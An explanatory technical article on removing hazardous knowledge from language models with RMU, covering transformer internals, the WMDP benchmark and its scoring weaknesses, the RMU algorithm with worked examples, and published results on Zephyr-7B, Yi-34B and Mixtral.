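# Representation-based unlearning of hazardous knowledge in language models

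## Unlearning, and where a language model's knowledge sits

Representation-based unlearning is a family of methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a language model after training. A language model is trained to predict text one piece at a time, and it learns from so much text that it can answer questions about pathogens or computer break-ins. The methods change the numbers the model computes between input and output when a text concerns a hazardous subject, and try to leave those numbers unchanged for other text. *The WMDP Benchmark*, by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), introduced the best-known method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), and a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry.

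### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. For each token, the model then keeps a running sum that starts as the embedding, and each layer adds its output to that sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. What one layer adds stays in the sum for all later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it. The value of the sum for one token at one layer is an activation (papers also write "hidden state" or "representation"). It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

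A layer has two parts. Its attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on the current token alone. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the activation h after layer l as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is the contribution of attention and mₗ that of the MLP. After the last layer the model multiplies the activation by one more matrix, the unembedding, and obtains a score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher the score, the more probable the token is as the next one. The same multiplication works on an activation from any layer, as *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) points out, so researchers can check which words rank highest halfway through the computation.

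Most researchers who look for a model's factual knowledge look in the MLPs. Leaving out some details, an MLP computes

MLP(x) = W₂ · f(W₁ · x)

The matrix W₁ expands the activation x into a longer list, the function f suppresses the weak entries, and W₂ brings the list back to its original length. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading the MLP computation as a memory. Each row of W₁ is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching column of W₂ is a value that the layer adds in proportion to the response. Geva and colleagues took 160 keys from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least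 one for every key. Passages in the lower layers often shared only their last word, while those in the upper layers tended to share a subject, such as television shows.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised example with the words "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head carries information about "Michael" to the token "Jordan". An MLP combines the two names into a single direction in the activation that represents the player, and the weights attached to that direction add "plays basketball" to the residual stream. Another attention head carries this to the last token, where "basketball" receives a high score. The prompt doesn't mention basketball, so that information comes from the weights.

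Meng and colleagues tested the idea by intervening on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They first ran it on 1,000 factual statements, such as one that places the Space Needle in Seattle. Then they added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run they kept the noise but restored selected internal values from the first run. Restoring the activation at layer 15, on the last token of the name, raised the probability by 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP contributions raised it by as much as 6.6 points, and restoring attention by only 1.6. They also rewrote a fact by changing the weights of one middle-layer MLP, and the new answer carried over to rephrased questions.

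*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) counts this and later editing work as strong evidence that models store facts in MLPs, though attention heads can recall facts too, as Beckmann notes. The tracing locates facts only roughly, because for MLPs it usually restores a band of neighbouring layers at once. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) also reports "surprising differences" between locating facts in this way and editing them. The evidence makes the middle layers a sensible place to intervene, but it does not identify which weights to delete.

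Researchers use a few standard measures to compare a model's activations before and after unlearning. The norm of an activation is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two activations and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between corresponding entries in two lists of numbers. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small, carefully chosen set of texts.

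### What it means to unlearn

Unlearning began as a privacy problem. The European Union's data protection regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Researchers asked whether a company could honour an erasure request without throwing away every model trained on the data.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the ideal formally. Let D be the training data and F the forget set, the part whose influence has to go. Exact unlearning requires that

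Unlearn(Train(D), F) and Train(D without F)

have the same probability distribution. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, and two runs on identical data produce different models. Approximate unlearning tolerates a gap: under some chosen measure of distance, the two distributions may differ by at most a small amount τ. The distance can compare the weights themselves or only the models' behaviour. Under either version the standard is a model that has never seen F.

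Retraining from scratch meets this standard by construction, and researchers often call it the "gold standard". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that hardly anyone can afford it, because the developer has to repeat all the training, possibly many times as new requests arrive. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) describes a cheaper scheme, which splits the data into subsets, trains a separate model on each, and retrains only the models whose subset contained the record. But a developer has to plan for this before training starts, so no one can apply it to a finished model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B, the example Bogen and colleagues give. Most unlearning work on language models therefore starts from the trained model and adjusts its weights. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) observes that the evidence of success is usually a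 set of tests rather than a mathematical guarantee.

Removing a domain of knowledge from a model differs from deleting a person's records. A deletion request identifies what to remove, even if finding every copy is hard, but a developer who wants a model without expertise in biological weapons has no such list. The relevant facts are scattered across textbooks, papers and web pages, and most are harmless on their own, but the model can combine them. Bogen and colleagues observe that one can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry curriculum, and that removing all of high-school chemistry would probably go too far.

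The forget set therefore becomes a sample of a subject, and the method has to generalise from the sample to the rest. For this reason, Li and colleagues designed RMU to work without access to the benchmark questions. *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which led the WMDP project, adds the practical reason that a collection of the most dangerous information, gathered in order to remove it, could itself leak or be stolen.

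Removing hazardous knowledge also has a different test of success from deleting data. After a company deletes one document, the model may still state a fact from it because the same fact appears in another document that the company is allowed to use. This is acceptable by the retraining standard, but if the fact concerns a weapon, the unlearning has failed. Yoon and colleagues conclude that a lower score on WMDP measures the suppression of a capability, and that researchers should stop calling it machine unlearning. They are right that such a score is no evidence of equivalence with a retrained model, but the broader use of the word has persisted.

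### Why refusal is not enough

The main safeguard against misuse is to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model still holds the hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues point to adversarial prompts that get past refusal training, and other work has shown that fine-tuning can undo it. Developers can also filter hazardous texts out of the training data, but that does not help with existing models, and someone can put the information back later by fine-tuning.

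The case for removing hazardous knowledge is that a successful jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the model's refusal) would then gain the attacker little. This holds only if the knowledge has left the weights and has not merely stopped reaching the output, which researchers have to establish by experiment for each method. Bogen and colleagues stress that even complete removal has a limit, because a user can paste the missing information into the prompt and a capable model can then reason with it.

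### Training on outputs and training on activations

Many unlearning methods target the model's outputs. Ordinary training changes the weights in small steps that make the next token of a training text more probable. Gradient ascent reverses these steps on the forget set, so that its texts become less probable. It has no natural stopping point, and running it too long can ruin the model's language in general. Negative preference optimization is a gentler variant. It treats the forget texts as rejected answers and compares their probability under the current model with their probability under the original. The push to make them less probable weakens as the current probability falls further below the original one. Yoon and colleagues class both methods as suppression of output likelihood, meaning that they move probability away from certain words under certain prompts.

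RMU and related methods compute their loss, the quantity that training reduces, from the activations at one chosen layer, the target layer, rather than from the words the model would have produced. RMU pushes the activations for hazardous text toward a fixed random vector and keeps those for a retain set of ordinary text close to their original values. Every later layer takes its input from the residual stream, so a disturbance at the target layer affects everything the model computes afterwards. The hope is that this makes the effect depend less on how a question is worded. Yoon and colleagues classify these methods as "obfuscation" because they make the model unreliable on the targeted inputs without making it resemble a retrained one.

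Li and colleagues built RMU on two earlier ideas. The first is that activations encode knowledge of the world, for which they cite Meng and colleagues. They credit the second, that changing activations changes behaviour, to representation engineering, an approach that Andy Zou and colleagues set out in 2023. RMU makes the change permanent by fine-tuning the weights that produce the activations.

### Served models and open weights

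How much protection unlearning must provide depends on who holds the weights. When a company keeps the weights on its own computers, customers send text and get text back, sometimes with token scores. An attacker can try any number of prompts but cannot inspect activations. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the company's interface, which could restore hazardous knowledge. The Center for AI Safety proposes unlearning after the customer has fine-tuned the model, just before it goes into service. Li and colleagues rely on this option when they exclude fine-tuning after unlearning from their threat model. The company can also put filters around the model, so unlearning need not provide all the protection.

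Anyone can download an open-weight model, read its activations and train it further. The developer cannot apply further unlearning to copies already downloaded, and, as Bogen and colleagues note, the weights come with no filters around them. Li and colleagues argue that unlearning still makes the model less useful to an attacker who does not modify it, but they say their work does not address relearning, the recovery of unlearned knowledge through further training. The Center for AI Safety reported that fine-tuning could also bring back knowledge removed by CUT, RMU's predecessor in the project's first release, so CUT did not reduce the risk from open models. A method that is adequate for a served model can therefore be close to useless for an open one.

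Unlearning also takes knowledge away from people who need it for defence, such as security analysts who have to understand attacks and vaccine researchers who have to understand viruses. Li and colleagues suggest combining unlearning with structured access, which Toby Shevlane proposed in 2022. The developer would serve the unlearned model to the general public and the unmodified one to approved users, including virologists, security professionals and the testers whom companies hire to attack their own systems. OpenAI had set a partial precedent by giving outside testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. The developer would have to verify who its customers are and what they intend, much as banks do under "know your customer" rules. Structured access also works only if the developer hosts the model, and the developer has to protect the unmodified weights from theft.

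## How hazardous knowledge is measured

To judge an unlearning method, researchers need to know how much a model knew about a hazardous subject beforehand and how much of that knowledge it can still use afterwards. Most measure both with WMDP, the benchmark that Li and colleagues published together with RMU. Until then, AI companies had mostly kept the details of such tests private, so outsiders could not use them to compare methods. The first release of WMDP had 4,157 questions. The final version has 3,668, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Each question has four options, one of which is correct.

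### Writing questions that are safe to publish

A public test of weapons knowledge could itself help an attacker, so Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels. The lowest is ordinary science, which a model should keep. The highest is information that would directly help someone build a weapon, which they did not want to publish. WMDP covers the middle level, with questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the most dangerous knowledge. For instance, research on making known pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to developing new ones. Some chemistry questions are neighbours, close to the boundary of what is sensitive. Separate questions cover the components of a cyberweapon, such as its payload and means of infection. Li and colleagues expected that removing the middle level would also remove much of the highest.

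The academics and technical consultants who wrote the questions began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take. In biology, these steps run from the first idea through design, construction and testing to release. In cybersecurity, they run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of it after a break-in. Of the cybersecurity questions, 1,242 concern finding weaknesses and preparing ways to exploit them, which is often the hardest part of an attack, and only 20 concern gathering information about a target. The writers mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, because removing it from a model would hurt legitimate users.

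Building the benchmark cost more than $200,000, or about $55 per question. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality, and the team dropped any that an expert flagged as sensitive. In biology and chemistry, two additional experts judged whether each question revealed sensitive information. Lawyers then helped check the benchmark against US export controls.

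### From letters to a score

A harmless question in the same format might read:

> Which gas does yeast release that makes bread dough rise?
> A. Oxygen
> B. Carbon dioxide
> C. Nitrogen
> D. Helium
> Answer:

The evaluation software compares the model's next-token scores for only the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest as the model's answer. If the correct answer is B, and B scores 14, A 12, C 11 and D 9, the model is marked correct even if some other word scored 15. The model does not have to write a sentence, and it cannot decline to answer. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy on average.

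Li and colleagues argue that a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that fails the questions probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A model that passes may still be unable to combine what it knows into the long sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, take the same view of biology benchmarks in general and find that many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz more than laboratory work. But the argument is weaker for a model deliberately trained to do badly on the subject, because the knowledge may still be in its weights.

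The benchmark also rests on the assumption that its questions are a good proxy for more dangerous ones. Li and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, using 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both before and after unlearning with RMU, the model's accuracy on these questions was similar to its accuracy on the public biology questions. This supports the assumption, but only for one model, one method and one subject. With 122 questions, the margin of error is also eight or nine percentage points. The withheld questions were written through the same process as the public ones, so they may share the same weaknesses.

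### Texts to forget and knowledge to keep

WMDP comes with text corpora to serve as forget sets. The biology corpus consists of papers from the biomedical database PubMed, including those the experts used to write the questions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that it contains 24,453 documents. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms associated with attacks. They had a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for technical detail about offensive methods, and kept those rated 9 or 10. They also collected general biology papers and ordinary computing texts as retain sets, though RMU uses Wikipedia text instead. They made no forget set for chemistry because they doubted that the benefit of unlearning it would justify the harm to the model's general abilities.

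The biology corpus matches its questions more closely than the cyber corpus does. *SHRED* (2026) took the longer words from each correct answer and searched for them in the forget corpus. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cyber questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A method can therefore do well on the biology questions by suppressing what is in the corpus, but it must generalise further to do well on the cyber questions. *SHRED* treats the gap as a failed assumption of the benchmark. That is a little harsh, since Li and colleagues set out to test whether a limited sample is enough to remove a whole subject, but researchers should still interpret the two scores differently.

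Researchers also have to check that unlearning leaves the model's other knowledge intact. The usual test is MMLU, which *ICCU* (2026) describes as about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The average score can hide damage in subjects close to the hazardous knowledge, so Li and colleagues also report college biology, virology, college computer science and computer security separately. A lower virology score is hard to interpret, and O'Brien and colleagues leave that subject out of their measure of harmless biology because it overlaps so much with WMDP.

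MMLU scoring also uses only the letter a model chooses, so a model can keep a decent score after losing the ability to hold a conversation. MT-Bench tests that ability by having GPT-4 grade a model's replies in multi-turn conversations out of 10. When Li and colleagues applied SCRUB, an older unlearning method from image classification, to Zephyr-7B, the model's MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 51.2%, but its MT-Bench score fell from 7.33 to 1.43.

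Li and colleagues also supply three tests that don't require hazardous material. Each test requires a method to remove a model's knowledge of one subject (economics, law or physics) while preserving its performance on the rest of MMLU. The forget sets come from openly licensed textbooks.

### Two ways to express a change

Raw scores are hard to compare between models that start at different levels. A more useful figure is the share of the accuracy above chance that unlearning takes away:

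removed share = (before − after) / (before − 25)

If a model scores 65% on a four-option test before unlearning and 35% afterwards, it has lost 30 of the 40 points it had above chance (25%), so the removed share is 75%. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses chance-adjusted accuracy to compare tests with different numbers of options. For four options, chance-adjusted accuracy is (accuracy − 25) / 75, and the removed share is the proportion by which it falls after unlearning.

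A second figure describes how much comes back when someone later trains the model further or asks in a different way:

recovered share = (recovered − unlearned) / (original − unlearned)

If further training raises the same model from 35% to 55%, it has regained 20 of the 30 lost points, a recovered share of 67%. A model that returns to 65% has a recovered share of 100%. Other experiments are needed to determine whether the training exposed old knowledge or taught it again, because the recovered share does not distinguish between the two.

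Both figures become unreliable when the model scored only slightly above chance before unlearning. A two-point error in the score after unlearning changes the removed share by 5 percentage points if the model began at 65%, and by 10 if it began at 45%. This matters for cybersecurity, where small models had low scores to begin with. Li and colleagues measured 44.0% for Zephyr-7B, only 19 points above chance, compared with 63.7% in biology. Even GPT-4 reached only 55.3% on the cyber questions in 2024.

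### Right answers without the knowledge

Both formulas count everything above 25% on the first test as knowledge, but some of it comes from skill at taking tests. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, and that "All of the above" and similar options are usually correct. The researchers also gave a small model, gemma-2b-it, each question with the options in all 24 possible orders. The model answered 172 questions correctly in every order, and it still did so for 39 of them when given only the options.

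O'Brien and colleagues looked systematically for questions that models can answer from the options alone. Three larger models, shown only the options, scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, has a reported training cutoff of December 2023, three months before WMDP appeared, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers. All three models were right on 405 questions, nearly a third of the biology set. If they had guessed independently and at random, all three would have been right on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust subset. One of their ordinary models scored 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest.

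Llama 3.3's total implies that it can still answer about a third of the 868 remaining questions from the options alone. Some of the 405 questions the filter removed may also have been sound, because a model that can reconstruct a question from four technical options may well know the subject. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, treats a correct answer from the options alone as a shortcut only if the model cannot also work out what the question was.

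The guessable questions also make 25% a poor estimate of what a model without the knowledge would score. O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove texts related to hazardous biology. With the stricter filter, a model still scored 39.9% on the full biology set, compared with 52.8% for a model trained on unfiltered data. By the formula above, filtering gives a removed share of only 46%. Part of the remaining score probably comes from general biology and texts the filter missed, but some of it must come from guessing from the options. An unlearned model that scores close to 25% may therefore be doing worse than a model that never learned the subject. In that case, it has lost both the knowledge and some of its ability to handle the questions.

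The same problem can distort measurements of recovery. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 21 cyber questions on which an attack had raised an unlearned model's accuracy. The correct option was the longest in 52% of them, but in only 14% of the 7 questions where the attack had not helped. The samples are very small, but the difference suggests that some apparent recovery is a return of test-taking habits, such as choosing the longest option.

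A model's answers to individual questions are less stable than its overall score. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares gave a cheap commercial model every biology and cyber question four times, rotating the answer options. Its overall cyber accuracy varied by less than one point, but it changed its answer to 37.4% of the cyber questions, compared with 9.2% when the options stayed in the same order. In biology, it changed only 10.6% of its answers when the options were rotated. A list of the cyber questions a model has "forgotten" is therefore of little use unless the researchers tested several option orders.

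A test that forces a choice among four answers also hides how a model fails. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option to the biology questions, an apology for not knowing the answer. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, a model unlearned with RMU 62.5%, and one unlearned with negative preference optimization 94.2%. The test ranked options by how probable their text was, so the apology may have ranked first because it is a common phrase and the technical options had become improbable. The higher rates are therefore not clear evidence that the unlearned models can detect gaps in their knowledge.

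Researchers can get closer to testing free-form answers by showing the model only the question and comparing the probabilities of the four answer texts, adjusted for length. The model cannot weigh the options against each other, so many of the shortcuts disappear. O'Brien and colleagues found 1,076 biology questions that work in this form, and their filtered models scored at chance on them. The scoring method can reverse the conclusion about whether unlearning worked. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), fine-tuning restored an unlearned model's original accuracy when the researchers trained and scored it on answer letters. Equivalent fine-tuning on the answer texts did not produce a similar recovery. A study that reports only letter accuracy can therefore overstate how much usable knowledge has returned. Neither scoring method shows what the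 model would write in response to an open question.

### Scores of recent models

WMDP has become easy for the strongest models. The table combines the 2024 results with scores from Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

| Model | Biology (%) | Cyber (%) | Chemistry (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | Li and colleagues |
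| GPT-4 | 82.2 | 55.3 | 64.7 | Li and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85.9 | – | 77.1 | Meta |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.8 | – | 82.0 | Meta |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7 | 91.0 | 81.0 | Meta |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.1 | 90.5 | 85.6 | Meta |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 90.3 | 91.1 | 87.2 | Meta |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0 | 90.1 | 85.3 | xAI |

In biology and cybersecurity, the last four models are within two points of one another, which is about the margin of error for biology. Meta cites a result in which human experts scored about 60% on a subset of the biology and chemistry questions. Newer models no longer reliably score higher than older ones. Grok 4.6 did slightly worse than Grok 4.5 in biology and chemistry, although it did better on the Virology Capabilities Test, a harder test of laboratory troubleshooting. That test still separates models well. Llama 4 Maverick is 4 points behind Muse Spark Contemplating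 on WMDP's biology questions, but 25.8 points behind on the virology test (26.1% against 51.9%).

Chemistry scores still differ between models, mainly among those with open weights. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores from 64.6% to 76.5% for four of these models, with a margin of error above four points because the test has only 408 questions. Scores from different reports are only roughly comparable because developers score answers differently. For example, the chemistry evaluation in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the probabilities of the answer options, while Meta collects written answers and discards refusals.

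WMDP is thus no longer much use for ranking the strongest models, but it remains useful for measuring how far a model's score falls after unlearning. A model that starts at 90% can fall 65 points before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing, more than three times as far as Zephyr-7B could fall on the cyber questions. Many published experiments, however, use models with 7 or 8 billion weights, for which the cyber results are the least certain.

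## The RMU procedure and its first results

To apply RMU, a developer needs a trained model, a forget set, a retain set and three numbers: the target layer ℓ, the length c of the target vector, and the weight α that the loss gives to changes in how the model processes ordinary text. The training is short; in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) repeated it on Zephyr-7B with 500 updates of four passages each, on two graphics processors.

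### The algorithm

The developer first loads two copies of the model. Training changes one copy, while the other stays frozen as a record of how the original model processes each text. The developer then draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every entry of an activation (4,096 entries in Zephyr-7B) and divides the resulting vector by its norm. This gives a unit vector u, which the developer multiplies by c to get the target vector. The developer draws u only once, so the target vector is the same for every token of every hazardous text.

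Each update has three steps:

1. Run a batch from the forget set through the trainable copy, and measure how far each token's activation at layer ℓ is from the target vector.
2. Run a batch from the retain set through both copies, and measure how far apart their activations at layer ℓ are for each token.
3. Combine the two measurements into one loss, and change the MLP weights in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ by a small step that reduces it.

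In symbols, with ‖ ‖ for the norm,

forget loss = mean over tokens of ‖h_updated − c·u‖²

retain loss = mean over tokens of ‖h_updated − h_frozen‖²

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

To remove two subjects at once, the developer alternates updates between them, one on biology and the next on cybersecurity. Neither loss depends on which word the model would predict next, so the forget set can be plain text, with no questions or approved answers.

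Li and colleagues found it sufficient to train three layers, which saves enough memory to make the method practical for a model with 34 billion weights. They changed only the MLPs in these layers because they regard MLPs as the part of the model that encodes knowledge. The activation at the target layer ℓ equals the activation at layer ℓ−3 plus everything the three trained layers add. Training doesn't change the earlier layers, so the three trained layers have to supply the whole difference between the original activation and the target vector. They also have to distinguish hazardous text from other text using the activations they receive.

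RMU changes only the MLP weights in three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers, roughly 7% of the model's total. All other weights stay the same, including those above the target layer.

The key-value picture of an MLP helps to explain how such a small change can be selective. If a key in the target layer responds to a token with strength r, one step of plain gradient descent on the forget loss changes the matching column of W₂ by an amount proportional to

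r · (c·u − h)

averaged over the tokens in the batch. Columns whose keys respond strongly to hazardous text therefore move furthest toward producing the target vector, and a column whose key stays silent does not move. If a key also responds to ordinary text, changing its column disturbs that text too, and the retain loss pushes back. The method depends on finding combinations of keys that respond to one kind of text and not the other.

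### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation had two entries instead of thousands. A token in a hazardous text has the activation h = (3, 1), the fixed direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), and c = 6.5. The target vector is then

c·u = (3.9, 5.2)

and the difference h − c·u is (−0.9, −4.2). The forget loss for this token is

0.9² + 4.2² = 0.81 + 17.64 = 18.45

The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For a squared distance, it is twice the difference, here (−1.8, −8.4). *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which builds a newer method on RMU, gives the same expression without the factor of two. Training moves against the gradient, so both entries increase, the second much faster.

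If a step could move the activation directly by a tenth of the gradient, h would become (3.18, 1.84) and the loss would fall to 11.81. Its norm would rise from 3.16 to 3.67, and its cosine similarity with u from 0.82 to 0.92. So the forget loss changes both the length and the direction of the activation. In the real procedure, a step changes weights, and the activation moves only as far as those weights allow.

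Suppose the same weight change also shifts one entry of the activation of a token in an ordinary text by 0.05. The squared difference is only 0.0025, but α is 1200 for Zephyr-7B, so this token adds 3.0 to the total loss. A shift of 0.12 would add about as much as the entire forget loss of the hazardous token. The retain term pulls the shifted entry back with a gradient of 2 · 1200 · 0.05 = 120, about 14 times the size of the gradient on the hazardous token.

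At the first update, the retain loss and its gradient are both zero because the two copies of the model are still identical, so the step follows the forget loss alone. The retain loss begins to act only after activations on ordinary text have shifted, and it then corrects the drift. It also protects only what the retain texts exercise.

### The random direction

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) confirms that RMU draws the entries of its random direction u from the interval between 0 and 1. Because none of the entries is negative, any two such directions are fairly similar. Most descriptions of RMU call u a random direction, which suggests that the directions used in different runs are unrelated.

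Let a and b be two lists of d independent numbers, each uniform on [0, 1). An entry has the average value 1/2, and the square of an entry has the average value 1/3. When d is large, sums are close to d times these averages:

a·b ≈ d · (1/2) · (1/2) = d/4

‖a‖² ≈ ‖b‖² ≈ d/3

cosine similarity = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) ≈ (d/4) / (d/3) = 3/4

Scaling the lists to length 1 does not affect the cosine. With 4,096 entries, the cosine typically differs from 0.75 by only about 0.005. Two runs of RMU with different random numbers therefore push along directions about 41 degrees apart. If the entries were equally likely to be negative or positive, the two directions would almost always be nearly perpendicular.

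The cosine between u and the vector whose entries are all equal is (1/2) / √(1/3), or about 0.87, which is an angle of about 30 degrees. About three-quarters of the squared length of u therefore lies along that vector, whatever numbers the developer draws. RMU's target is mostly a uniform upward shift of every entry, with some random variation added. Repeating RMU with a new random seed is a weak test of whether the direction matters, because the new direction resembles the old one. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* also describes a variant that draws the direction from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, which allows negative entries.

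### Settings for three models

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models: Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several MLPs and each token passes through only some of them.

| Model | Target layer ℓ | Length c | Retain weight α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1200 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1600 |

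Zephyr and Mixtral have 32 layers and Yi has 60, so the target layer is about a quarter of the way through in all three. Papers number the layers differently. *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, a post on the Alignment Forum, places the loss for Zephyr at the start of layer 8, which is the same as the end of layer 7.

The lengths differ by a factor of 46. A suitable c depends on how large the model's activations are at the target layer, and Dang and colleagues found that the forget loss stops converging when the original activations are longer than c. The values of α are hard to compare for the same reason. When c is much larger than the original activations, the forget loss starts at about c², which is 90,000 for c = 300. Yi's retain loss can then grow to about 257 before it matches the initial forget loss once weighted by α. For Zephyr, c² is about 42, and a retain loss of 0.035 is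 enough. Each model therefore needs its own search for settings. These figures don't show that Yi had less protection, because whether a given drift is harmful depends on the normal size of the activations.

Finding good settings is not easy. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024), which applied RMU to Meta's Llama-3 8B, reports that most combinations of settings either had no effect or badly damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers tried values of α from 1 to 10,000 and between 100 and 300 batches of training, and settled on an α of 1,000 and 250 batches. When other researchers' comparisons show poor results for RMU, poor tuning may therefore be the cause. Choosing the settings also requires some measure of hazardous knowledge, usually WMDP itself, so the WMDP questions can influence the outcome even though the model is never trained on them.

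### What the model reads during unlearning

RMU needs little hazardous text. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* that the standard procedure uses only the first 600 of about 25,000 available articles and makes one pass through them. They tried smaller random samples of the biology forget set on Zephyr-7B. Using 5% of the texts with more passes lowered accuracy on the biology questions almost as much as using the full set. A similar drop with 1% took more than 70 passes. MMLU accuracy held up in both cases.

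Pal and colleagues attribute much of the effect to a small number of keywords in the forget set. This fits how RMU trains the model, which learns to produce the target vector whenever a text looks like the forget set, and technical vocabulary is a good sign of that. A twentieth of the texts can hardly contain the answers to most of the questions, so accuracy must fall mainly because the model recognises the subject, not because training erases individual facts.

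Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of their own retain sets because they found that RMU works better when the retain set is clearly different from the forget set. Otherwise the model relearns what it is meant to forget. A general virology paper shares much of its vocabulary with a hazardous one, so the retain loss would preserve many of the activations that the forget loss is meant to change. However, Wikitext gives the model almost no information about how to tell hazardous biology from harmless biology, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method also removes knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

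Li and colleagues left chemistry out of the unlearning because removing it would likely damage general ability. They were most confident about unlearning biology, where some knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, is mainly useful to attackers. In cybersecurity, defenders need most of the same knowledge as attackers. The chemistry questions still provide a rough check on how selective the procedure is. In the first release of the WMDP paper, which used RMU's predecessor CUT, Li and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity in Zephyr-7B and tested all three subjects. Accuracy on chemistry fell from 44.2% to 40.5%, a loss of 19% of the model's accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, a loss of 89% on the same measure.

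### Results in 2024

The table gives the scores Li and colleagues published for RMU and for three older methods they tried on Zephyr-7B. The last two columns give the shares removed.

| Model | Biology (%) | Cyber (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | Removed, biology | Removed, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 | – | – |
| with LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 | 11% | 24% |
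| with SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 | 51% | 25% |
| with SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 | 35% | 47% |
| with RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 | 84% | 83% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 7.65 | – | – |
| with RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 7.59 | 89% | 84% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 8.30 | – | – |
| with RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 8.17 | 82% | 79% |

RMU removed about four-fifths or more of the above-chance accuracy in every case. Scores on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell by between one and two points, and scores on MT-Bench, which tests conversation, fell by at most 0.23 points out of 10. Yi-34B started with a considerably higher biology score than Zephyr-7B but finished with almost the same score, so in these models greater initial knowledge did not make unlearning less effective.

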